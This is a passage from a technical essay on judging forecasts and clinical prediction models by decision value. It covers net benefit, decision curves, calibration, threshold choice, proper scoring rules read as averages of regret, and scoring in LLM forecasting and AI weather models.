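Peirce published the formula in November 1884 in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, the short *Science* article that also contained his score for Finley's forecasts. He gave each true positive a profit *p* and each false positive a loss *l*, so the average profit per prediction is (*p* × TP − *l* × FP)/N. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* shows that dividing this average by *p* gives net benefit. If a correct tornado warning was worth $9 and a false one cost $1, Finley's forecasts earned $180 over the season, as much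 as 20 correct warnings with no false ones.

Peirce also saw that the method could extend to questions with more than two answers. According to Beh's *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (2024), Peirce wrote that one would then have to "assign relative values or measures to the different kinds of mistakes". He said he had a solution but didn't print it. Vickers and Elkin added a way to use the formula when nobody knows *p* or *l*, by deriving their ratio from the threshold.

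### ADNEX in patients

ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model with an AUROC of 0.91, is a good test case because Van Calster and colleagues published its full results at a 10% threshold. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women who were recruited between 2015 and 2019 and had surgery. Of these women, 434 had malignant tumors. The table shows what would have happened if surgeons had followed various policies. "Missed" means a woman with cancer would have had the conservative operation.

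| Who gets extensive surgery | Cancers treated | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 434 | 0 | 51.5% | 0 |
| Everyone | 434 | 0 | 460 | 48.5% | 0.428 |
| ADNEX risk of 10% or more | 414 | 20 | 164 | 79.4% | 0.443 |
| Recalibrated risk of 10% or more | 427 | 7 | 269 | 69.1% | 0.444 |
| Only women with cancer | 434 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.485 |

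ADNEX's net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.443. Extensive surgery for everyone has a net benefit of 0.428, so ADNEX improves on it by 0.0144. This is a better comparison than conservative surgery for everyone, which has a net benefit of zero, because a surgeon who acts at a 10% risk would never choose conservative surgery for so many women with cancer.

ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumors the extensive operation, while 20 women with cancer would have had too little surgery. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, those 20 misses offset 180 of the operations avoided. That leaves a net gain of 116 avoided operations, or 13 per 100 women. Researchers often describe net benefit this way, as unnecessary treatments avoided without missing any more disease. The phrase describes an equivalent gain, not the actual outcome, because the 20 women with cancer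 would still have had too little surgery.

How valuable a model appears depends heavily on the scale. Some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence, so that a perfect model scores 1. On that scale, ADNEX scores 0.91, but extensive surgery for everyone scores 0.88. On the scale of relative economic value, where that default policy scores 0, ADNEX scores only 0.25. This means ADNEX delivers a quarter of the improvement that a perfect test could make over extensive surgery for everyone.

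That quarter depends partly on who the patients are. Almost half the women in this group had cancer, so relatively few could be spared an unnecessary operation. In a hospital where 20% had cancer, a model with the same hit rate (95%) and false alarm rate (36%) would avoid the equivalent of 43 unnecessary operations per 100 women, more than three times as many as in this group. Those rates would probably differ somewhat in another hospital, but the example shows why a net benefit measured in one population can't simply be applied to another.

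Using a model can also have downsides, such as an invasive test to obtain one of its inputs. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. The analyst divides one by that number to get the "test harm" and subtracts it from the net benefit. ADNEX would keep its advantage for any doctor willing to run it on at least 70 women to find one cancer.

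Clinicians from several countries, consulted about ADNEX, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5% a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer treated, and at 40% only one and a half. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default throughout this range. Each point on the curve assumes that the surgeon sorts patients at their own threshold, and using someone else's can remove the benefit. For a surgeon whose threshold is 5%, the 20 cancers missed with a 10% cut-off are as bad as 380 unnecessary operations, which is more than the 296 that the cut-off avoids. That surgeon would do better to operate extensively on everyone than to use a colleague's 10% cut-off.

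### How poor calibration does harm

Net benefit measures the harm from dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100, which doesn't change the AUROC. Surgeons using a 10% threshold would then operate conservatively on every woman, for a net benefit of zero, compared with 0.428 for treating everyone.

Overestimation can make a model worse than treating no one. Suppose a treatment is risky enough that doctors want at least a 20% chance of disease before they use it, so a false positive costs a quarter of what a true positive is worth. A model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

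| Patients | Have the disease | Observed risk | Model's stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 1% | 5% |
| 250 | 10 | 4% | 25% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 90% |

The model ranks the groups correctly and has an AUROC of 0.87. Doctors who believe its predicted risks will treat the patients in the lower two rows of the table, 40 with the disease and 260 without it. The net benefit is (40 − 260/4)/1,000, or −0.025. If the predicted risks matched the observed risks, doctors would treat only the last 50 patients. The AUROC would still be 0.87, but the net benefit would be (30 − 20/4)/1,000, or +0.025.

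All the harm comes from the group of 250, whose stated risk is on the wrong side of the threshold. Telling the 50 sickest patients that their risk is 90% when it is 60% changes no decision at this threshold, so it does no harm. It could change the decision about a treatment with a threshold of 75%.

A perfectly calibrated model can't do this kind of harm. If everyone above the threshold has a risk above it, treating them adds to net benefit, and leaving the others untreated avoids a loss. The model must then do at least as well as treating everyone or no one. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, point out that some miscalibration is unavoidable in practice, and they work out how a cautious doctor should allow for it. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a patient's stated risk is 4%. Withholding treatment could be a serious mistake if the true risk is higher than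 stated, whereas treating would be a small mistake if the true risk is lower, because a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. They pick the threshold that minimizes the worst possible regret, which is the gap between the result of the chosen threshold and that of the best one in hindsight. Because a miss is so much worse in this example, the chosen threshold is somewhat below 5%. In data on traumatic brain injury, they found realistic cases in which this adjustment improved net benefit.

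ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated in the test data, where the women had 23% more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by refitting the probabilities to the outcomes, which moved many women above the 10% threshold. The recalibrated model would have caught 13 more cancers but led to 105 more unnecessary operations. Accuracy falls by ten percentage points because there are 92 more errors overall. Net benefit rises very slightly because catching 13 cancers is worth 117 unnecessary operations. The same data were used for both the correction and the test, so even this small gain may be overstated.

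An analyst could also keep the original probabilities and look for the cut-off that would have done the least harm. With harms weighted nine to one, that cut-off was 6% for the original ADNEX. Like the hindsight thresholds in weather forecasting, this search conceals miscalibration, because a surgeon reading the original probabilities would have had no reason to act at 6%. Net benefit reveals the miscalibration because it sets the cut-off at the threshold the surgeon would actually use.

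### Who chooses the threshold?

Calculating net benefit requires a risk threshold, which is a value judgment, and critics can fairly ask whose judgment it should be. Vickers and colleagues reply that anyone using a model to make a decision needs a threshold anyway. If a model estimates a man's risk of aggressive prostate cancer at 40% and nobody can say whether that justifies a biopsy, the model can't help with the decision, and there is no point in calculating its net benefit.

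Doctors can usually give a threshold if the question is concrete. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking at most how many patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. Analysts can also calculate a threshold from explicit scores for each outcome. Rothblum and Yona cite a colorectal cancer example in which a missed cancer scores −100, a detected one −11, an unnecessary procedure −1 and a correct all-clear 0. Detecting a cancer then gains 89 and an unnecessary procedure loses 1, so the threshold is 1 in 90, or 1.1%. The scores are still judgments, but others can see them and object to particular ones.

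Patients also differ in the risk at which they would accept a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who may want one at a low risk, with an older man who dislikes invasive procedures and may accept one only at a much higher risk. A curve is useful because it shows net benefit across these different thresholds. If one model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, both men's doctors can use it. If two models' curves cross within that range, neither is best for everybody, and the choice depends on the patient's threshold.

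Some researchers instead let the data choose the threshold. A popular method in medicine is to maximize Youden's index, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which dates from 1950 and, as Beh shows, is identical to Peirce's score for Finley. Van Calster and colleagues object that anyone who maximizes the index assumes the right threshold is the prevalence. Among the women in the ADNEX study the prevalence was 49%, and using that as the threshold means counting a missed cancer as about as bad as one unnecessary operation.

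Net benefit can be misused in the same way. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, tested three AI systems on mammograms from 663,606 patients in Moscow. They credit Peirce with the formula but replace its false positives with true negatives, so correctly clearing a healthy woman counts against the system. They then set each system's threshold where this curve crosses a second one based on errors. With these thresholds, the systems caught up to 99% of the mammograms that radiologists had rated suspicious, compared with at most 72% using Youden's index. They correctly cleared as few as 48% of normal mammograms, compared with at least 75% using Youden's index. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many needless follow-ups a detected cancer is worth, which can't be determined from where the two curves cross.

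### Thresholds nobody would use

A decision curve can cover thresholds from 0% to 100%, but a model may look best at thresholds no doctor holds. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate biopsy curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. In their hypothetical study, 10% of men have aggressive cancer. At a 10% threshold, using the prediction model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men. Below 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone does better, but only men with an extreme fear of cancer would have a threshold that low. Vickers and colleagues note that such thresholds could make sense for skin biopsies, which are much safer.

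Clinicians should choose the range of thresholds before anyone looks at the results, because otherwise a researcher could report only the part of the curve where the model does well. *Reporting and interpreting decision curve analysis*, by Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, describes the curve as covering only clinically reasonable thresholds.

High thresholds also have a statistical problem, because few patients have risks that high. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, tested a model on 500 heart attack patients, 36 of whom had the outcome it predicted. The usual method of estimating uncertainty resamples the same patients. At thresholds near the highest risk the model gave anyone, it produced a net benefit of zero with no margin of error, only because there were almost no patients left to count. Cruz and Korthauer's Bayesian method showed wide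 uncertainty at these thresholds and suggested that using the model there would probably do harm.

### One exchange rate for every patient

The formula gives every true positive the same weight, so the 20 cancers that ADNEX missed count equally, regardless of their stage or how much each woman would have gained from extensive surgery.

The effect of treatment enters the calculation through the threshold. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of its users a serious side effect, which they take to be as bad as a heart attack. The threshold is a 10% risk, because treating 100 patients at that risk prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

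That works if the drug helps everyone to the same degree. Suppose instead two patients both have an 8% risk of a heart attack, and the drug would cut it by a fifth for one and by a tenth for the other. Treating 100 people like the first prevents 1.6 heart attacks and causes one side effect. Treating 100 like the second prevents only 0.8 and also causes one side effect. The first should take the drug and the second shouldn't, but a model that predicts only the risk of a heart attack gives both the same prediction, so no single threshold is right for both.

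Vickers and colleagues answer that decision curve analysis has a separate version for models that predict how much each patient would benefit from treatment. This version needs more information, because doctors can observe whether a patient had a heart attack but not whether the same patient would have had one under the other treatment. Researchers using ordinary risk models can partly account for differences in benefit by drawing separate curves for groups of patients known to respond differently to treatment.

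### Does a margin of error change the decision?

Most medical research reports a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and readers tend to distrust a benefit whose interval includes zero. Decision analysts often leave these intervals out. Vickers and colleagues imagine a traveler rushing home with records of journey times on two bus routes. One averages 30 minutes and the other 35, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The traveler should still take the route with the shorter average, because they can't wait for better data and the records give no reason to prefer the other one.

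Van Calster and colleagues report an interval for ADNEX's net benefit, 0.411 to 0.475, but note that using it to judge clinical utility contradicts the principles of decision analysis. The interval includes 0.428, the net benefit of treating everyone, but that doesn't make ADNEX's advantage doubtful, because a sample that happens to contain more cancers raises both net benefits together. The difference between them is much less uncertain, because it depends only on the 296 operations avoided and the 20 cancers missed. A standard calculation from those counts puts the difference between 0.004 and 0.025, or between 3 and 23 unnecessary operations avoided per 100 women.

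If the study had included only 200 women with the same proportions, the interval for the margin would have run from −0.008 to 0.037. Surgeons following a rule that requires statistical significance would then reject ADNEX and keep performing extensive surgery on everyone. Yet the best estimate would still favor ADNEX by the same 0.0144, and surgeons would still have to choose one operation or the other for the next patient.

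Cruz and Korthauer accept this reasoning for someone who cares only about the average result. But they argue that replacing established care is different, because a hospital that adopts an inferior method too early may suffer losses it can't recover. Someone averse to that risk could reasonably keep the existing practice until the evidence is stronger. They propose reporting the probability that a model beats both defaults. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, this probability is above 99% by a rough calculation. With 200 women it would be about 90%, and hospitals might disagree about whether that is high enough.

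Both sides of the disagreement would use uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data. Cruz and Korthauer measure this with the expected value of perfect information, the average gain in net benefit from learning for certain which policy is best. By the same rough calculation, removing all the sampling uncertainty from the 894-woman study would be worth less than one extra cancer treated per 100,000 women. After a study of 200 women, removing it would be worth about 57 extra cancers treated per 100,000. These figures cover only the uncertainty from which women happened to enter the study. They don't cover the possibility that patients at another hospital differ, which a larger sample from the same hospitals wouldn't resolve.

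## Are accuracy scores already averages of decision value?

A decision curve shows how a model performs at every threshold, but people who rank or train models usually want a single number, and they often use an accuracy score. Several common accuracy scores are averages of the losses users suffer from a forecast's errors, so the criticism that such scores ignore decisions is too strong. These scores differ mainly in how much weight they give each kind of user.

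### One forecast and all its users

In the cost–loss model, a user's regret is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight. It is C after a false alarm and L − C after a miss. Dividing by L gives *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* = C/L is the cost–loss ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and it happens. Users with ratios up to 0.7 protected and have nothing to regret. Users with higher ratios did not protect, and each regrets 1 − *c*. If the users' ratios range evenly from 0 to 1, their average regret is the area under 1 − *c* between 0.7 and 1:

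∫ (1 − *c*) d*c*, from *c* = 0.7 to *c* = 1, = 0.3²/2 = 0.045

The squared error of this forecast is 0.3² = 0.09, which is twice as much. If the event had not happened, the users with ratios up to 0.7 would have protected for nothing. Their average regret would have been 0.7²/2 = 0.245, again half the squared error of 0.49. The same holds for any probability, so

Brier score = 2 × average regret over all *c* from 0 to 1

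Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit the factor of two when they state this theorem but include it in their appendix proof. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, get the same factor by scaling the costs of the two errors to add up to 2 instead of 1. The factor never changes which model ranks first, but it matters to anyone who wants to read the score as a cost.

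Percentage correct is simpler, because it describes only the user with a ratio of 1/2. For that user, both errors carry a loss of 1/2, so accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues point out that ranking screening models by accuracy therefore means treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

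Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also an average of regret, but with a weight of 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)]. For the forecast of 0.7, the weighted regret is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. A user with a ratio of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a user with a ratio of 0.5. The weighting explains why a failed forecast of 99.9% falls 230 points below a failed forecast of 99% on the log score. The whole gap comes from users with ratios between 0.99 and 0.999, who would protect on the higher forecast but not on the lower one. There can't be many of them, since protection would save them at most 1% of the loss.

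The theory behind these results began with exams. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted students to state a probability for each possible answer, so they looked for scoring systems under which students would do best by being honest. They found a method for generating a practically endless supply of such systems. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, then described a way of comparing forecasters that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions. Adding up the regret across values of *c*, with any choice of weights, gives a proper scoring rule. This is because each user's expected regret is lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe, so the weighted sum is lowest then too.

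An average over so many users can hide large differences between them. Finley's tornado forecasts, restated as probabilities, had a Brier score 14% better than the base rate's, so they removed 14% of the total regret that users with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have had without them. A user with a ratio of 0.1 could have avoided 39% of their regret, while users with ratios above 0.28, nearly three-quarters of this hypothetical population, gained nothing.

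### What AUROC averages over

Because only the ranking of cases affects AUROC, it seems to have nothing to do with costs. But the statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, if the forecasts are calibrated, it too is an average of regret:

AUROC = 1 − (average regret) / [2 × base rate × (1 − base rate)]

This average is taken over the model's own forecasts, as if each one were some user's cost–loss ratio. For example, the calibrated frost forecaster who served the three farmers used only four probabilities over 200 nights, 40 of which had frost.

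| Forecast, treated as a user's ratio | Nights | That user's average regret per night |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 70 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.055 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.010 |

The average regret, weighted by the number of nights, is 0.03625. Dividing this by 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.887, the same figure we get by comparing every frosty night with every frost-free one.

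A user with a ratio of 2% gets half the weight only because half the nights were mild. Hand objected that how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm then depends on the model. If two hospitals' models give different spreads of risk for the same patients, AUROC weighs missed cancers differently for each model. Flores and colleagues add that a model's probabilities estimate how likely an outcome is, not how much it matters, and that rare outcomes are often the harmful ones.

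This is a strong objection to choosing a model by AUROC when each patient's treatment is a separate decision. It has less force when a clinic has limited places and must decide which patients come first, because the task is then to rank them. The equation doesn't hold for a miscalibrated model, so AUROC can't be interpreted in terms of cost this way.

### When one forecast is better for everyone

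If forecast A leaves every user with no more regret than forecast B does, A scores at least as well as B under every proper scoring rule, whatever weights the rule uses. David Blackwell worked out the general condition for this, called sufficiency, in the early 1950s, and Ehrendorfer and Murphy applied it to weather forecasts in 1988. A is sufficient for B if someone who had only A could relabel its forecasts or add random noise to them and get forecasts that behave statistically just like B's.

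The frost forecaster's probabilities are sufficient for the yes-or-no version, since anyone can turn "50% or more" into "frost". That is why none of the three farmers did worse with probabilities. A farmer given only the yes or no can't recover the probabilities.

Many pairs of forecasts have no such order. For example, two forecasters might cover the same 100 nights, 18 of which have frost. Both are perfectly calibrated, but forecaster A is good at spotting safe nights and forecaster B is good at spotting dangerous ones.

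| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast | 0% on 55 nights (no frosts) | 10% on 90 nights (9 frosts) |
| Higher forecast | 40% on 45 nights (18 frosts) | 90% on 10 nights (9 frosts) |
| Accuracy, calling frost at 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.325 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Relative economic value at C/L = 0.05 | 0.67 | 0 |
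| Relative economic value at C/L = 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |

B has the better Brier score but is useless to a grower with a ratio of 0.05. B's forecast chance of frost is never below 10%, so this grower would protect every night, as they would with no forecast. With A, they can skip 55 nights and never lose a crop. For a grower with a ratio of 0.5, B is useful and A is not, because A's forecasts never go above 40% and this grower would never protect.

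Users with a cost–loss ratio below about 0.26 should prefer A, and those with ratios from there up to 0.9 should prefer B. Above 0.9, neither forecast leads anyone to protect. Accuracy and the Brier score favor B. Log loss favors A because it gives extra weight to low ratios, and AUROC also favors A. All the real cost–loss ratios that Richardson listed, from drying raisins to gritting roads, were 0.125 or lower, so all of those users would be better off with A, despite its worse Brier score.

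Murphy and Ehrendorfer found in 1987 that a given Brier score is compatible with a range of values to a particular user, so value can fall while the Brier score improves. The problem is worse with more than two possible outcomes. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* starts from an earlier proof that accuracy and value need not rank forecasts the same way in that case, and considers a fruit orchard with three possible weather states and three possible actions.

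### The quarrel over the Brier score

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) worried that medical researchers were using the Brier score to recommend tests and treatments. In one Zika study, a diagnostic rule that caught 81% of infections and correctly cleared 58% of uninfected patients had a much worse Brier score than a rule that caught 29% and cleared 97%. Most doctors would prefer the first rule for a serious disease with a safe treatment.

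Their main example is a surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes that may contain cancer. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence, so low thresholds such as 5% make sense. One test catches 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of healthy patients, while another catches 50% and clears 95%. The last column of the table shows the regret calculated from these figures for users with thresholds spread evenly between 5% and 20%.

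| Who gets the operation | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average regret, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Positive on the specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| No one | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

The sensitive test has a much worse Brier score than the specific one, and a worse score even than operating on no one. These Brier scores treat a positive test as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%, so they are simply error rates. When Assel and colleagues instead gave each result its true probability of cancer, the gap shrank, but the specific test still scored better, at 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test.

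Their objection also applies to models that give probabilities. They shifted a calibrated model's outputs up or down. The version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, because overestimating risk is the safer error for this surgeon.

They conclude that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical value. This seems right as a warning about how researchers were using the score. But the regret calculation shows that the problem comes from the range of thresholds the score averages over. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is better above it. Four-fifths of the users in the Brier score's average have thresholds above 20%, but no surgeon making this decision does.

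### Averaging over plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues therefore keep the average and drop the implausible users. An analyst chooses a range of thresholds from *a* to *b*, by the same clinical reasoning that sets the limits of a decision curve. Any forecast below *a* becomes *a*, and any forecast above *b* becomes *b*, which Flores and colleagues call clipping. With *p* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0), the average regret within the range is

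[mean of (*y* − clipped *p*)² − mean of (*y* − clipped *y*)²] / [2(*b* − *a*)]

The second term subtracts the score of a perfect forecast, which clipping also pulls away from 0 and 1.

Here too the printed theorem omits the 2, but an example shows that it is needed. Suppose the forecast is 0.7, the event doesn't happen, and users' ratios range from 5% to 20%. Everyone in the range protects unnecessarily, so each user's regret equals their ratio, and the average is 0.125. The formula with the 2 gives the same result, (0.2² − 0.05²)/(2 × 0.15) = 0.125. Without the 2 it would give 0.25, which is more than the largest regret any user in the range could have, 0.2.

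Restricting the range to between 5% and 20% reverses the ranking of the two frost forecasters. Forecaster A's users have an average regret of 0.034 in that range, compared with 0.073 for forecaster B's users, although B has the better Brier score overall. For the lymph node decision, the restricted average ranks the sensitive test first, as net benefit does. But it ranks the specific test slightly ahead of operating on everyone, while net benefit at 5% ranks it well behind. They differ because operating on everyone is a sound policy at 5% and worthless at 20%. A surgeon whose threshold is firmly 5% should use net benefit at 5%.

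Flores and colleagues also simulated the example again, with a million patients, and report that the restricted score ranks the tests and models almost exactly as net benefit at 5% does. This simulation is less convincing than their algebra because the supposedly well-calibrated model scores worse than the one that underestimates risk, both overall and within the range. That shouldn't happen under a proper scoring rule if the first model really is calibrated, and it doesn't happen in the original study. The original figures are better evidence, because the overestimating model has the higher net benefit at all three thresholds between 5% and 20%, so a score restricted to that range should favor it too.

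An alternative to a new score is to average net benefit over the same range. Millard and colleagues show that net benefit and regret always pick the same model at any single threshold, but they warn against adding up either measure across thresholds without checking what this assumes about losses. Net benefit gives a true positive the same value for every patient. Flores and colleagues think this is wrong for prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. A man who dreads the side effects gains less from treatment, even if he has cancer. Regret accounts for this by fixing the loss from an untreated cancer and letting the burden of treatment vary.

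That is also an assumption, and it would fail if patients disagreed about the value of survival. The choice matters a great deal over the full range of thresholds from 0 to 1, but hardly at all over a narrow range. Converting the net benefit shortfall into regret means multiplying it by 1 − *c*, which falls only from 0.95 to 0.80 as the threshold *c* rises from 5% to 20%.

Another proposal is to keep all the thresholds but give the most weight to those near the one experts favor. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this with a bell-like curve that analysts can center on a low threshold. Flores and colleagues object that experts would have to say how quickly the weight should fall on either side, and few doctors could do that. Asking for the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds is easier. However, the weight then drops abruptly to zero at those limits, so a doctor with a threshold of 19%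 counts fully and one with 21% doesn't count at all.

Clipping also weakens the incentive to report honestly. The restricted score is still proper, since nobody can gain by misreporting, but it no longer penalizes every false report. With a range of 5% to 20%, a forecaster who believes 30% can say 90% and score the same. That is harmless for the decision being scored, but it could be dangerous if another doctor used the same number for a riskier treatment.

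### A breast cancer model that comes last and first

Flores and colleagues tried the method on tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it. The historical standard is 1.66%, some researchers use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. A Brier score gives each of these thresholds the same weight as 40%, which nobody proposes.

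The comparison used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium and four models. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density as an input and one without. The other two used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, and the researchers tuned one of them to a threshold of 2%.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Restricted Brier score | Restricted log loss |
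|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The tuned model has by far the worst overall Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it has the best score, about 18% lower than theirs. Its overall score is poor because its regret rises steeply at higher thresholds, which don't matter to a doctor prescribing tamoxifen. Choosing a model by AUROC would not have selected it either.

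Moving the limits of the range moderately didn't change the winner. But this is one dataset, and the table gives no margins of error. The other three models also tie to every printed digit within the range, despite their different AUROCs, so the choice among them seems to have made almost no difference to these decisions. Still, the case shows that a sensible range can reverse a ranking that looks decisive.

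### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues checked how often researchers use such scores by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the measures used for yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

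The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. They found the counts for accuracy and AUROC reliable in that sample, and the gap is too wide for small errors to matter. Most of these papers therefore judge classifiers either for a user with a ratio of 1/2 or by a ranking measure. Some may be right to, for example when both errors are equally bad. Flores and colleagues argue that separate decisions with uncertain thresholds are more common, and that the field rarely uses the scores that fit them.

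### Scoring rules as training rewards

A scoring rule can also shape a forecaster during training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date. It answered each question eight times, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

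The team repeated this with five proper scoring rules. Since all five reward honesty, a perfect learner would learn to give the same forecasts under each. A real learner relies on differences in score between a few sampled answers, and the size of those differences depends on the rule. Suppose an event happens and two of the answers were 1% and 5%. The log score separates them by 1.61, about 17 times as much as it separates 41% from 45%. The Brier score separates the first pair only 1.7 times as much as the second.

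On 965 new questions, all five trained models beat the original, whose Brier score was 0.186. The models trained on the Brier score and the log score both reached 0.165. In the first run, the Brier-trained model had a better AUROC than the log-trained model, 0.751 against 0.741, but when the researchers trained each version three more times with different random seeds, both averaged 0.740.

In the repetition, the Brier-trained and log-trained models still differed in the kind of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split forecasting error into bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), lack of information about the outcome, and noise (random variation unrelated to the outcome). The Brier-trained models picked up more information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less noise. This could matter to a user even when the scores are equal.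 Averaging many answers can cancel out much of the noise, so noise is a bigger problem for someone who acts on a single answer.

Two of the rules weighted users' thresholds explicitly. Beta(2,8) gave most weight to thresholds around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) to those around 50%. In the main evaluation, neither of the models trained on these rules was the best for its intended users. The Beta(2,8) model came third on its own rule, behind the log-trained and Brier-trained models, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five on its own rule.

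The differences on the Beta(2,8) rule were small, and the model trained on that rule did come first in a check with one answer per question. Turtel and colleagues ran the two Beta versions only once and used the same training settings for every rule, which may have suited some rules better than others. For now, a developer who knows the users' thresholds has good reason to test models with a score restricted to those thresholds, but there is little evidence that training on such a score will produce a better model for those users.

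## Does the ranking of AI weather models change when decisions are scored?

Developers often rank weather models with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from a single event to a quantity such as temperature. For every temperature *x*, it takes the forecast probability F(*x*) that the temperature will be *x* or lower, squares its distance from what happened, and adds up the results:

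CRPS = ∫ [F(*x*) − 1(*y* ≤ *x*)]² d*x*

Here *y* is the observed temperature, and 1(*y* ≤ *x*) is 1 if *y* was at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Since the Brier score is twice the average regret of users with cost–loss ratios from 0 to 1, the CRPS is also an average over users, who differ in both their ratios and the temperatures they care about. Very few of them face a decision like a fruit grower's on a cold night.

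In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) tested whether two models with similar CRPS are equally useful to particular users. They compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model trained on past weather that generates possible future weather one day at a time. Both ensembles had 50 members, and the forecasts covered 2021 and ran up to 15 days ahead. Simulated users in Europe had to decide whether to protect crops from frost, whether to protect people from heat, or how much wind power to promise a buyer.

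### One frost decision, step by step

The frost task has two settings. The first is a temperature θ, between −4 °C and 4 °C, at or below which an unprotected crop dies. The crop is safe at θ + 3 °C or above, and damage rises steadily as the temperature falls from there to θ. The second setting, *r*, sets how bad a missed frost is compared with unnecessary protection. Losing the whole crop costs 10*r*, and protecting a crop that was never in danger costs 10(1 − *r*). Protection that saves the whole crop costs nothing, so these costs are closer to regret than to the grower's total expenses.

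Suppose θ is 0 °C and *r* is 0.6, and the 50 members of an ensemble give three different temperatures:

| Forecast temperature | Members | Cost if protected | Cost if unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 °C (crop would die) | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 °C (half the damage) | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 °C (crop would be safe) | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Average over 50 members | | 2 | 3 |

Protecting has the lower average cost, so the grower protects, with an expected cost of 2. If the temperature is then 5 °C, the observed cost is 4, because the protection was unnecessary. The cost gap is the difference between the observed and expected costs, which is 2.

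A forecast is decision-calibrated for a user if its expected and observed costs are equal on average, making the cost gap zero. In the example, if the three temperatures occur 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, the observed cost averages 2, the same as the expected cost, so the forecast is decision-calibrated.

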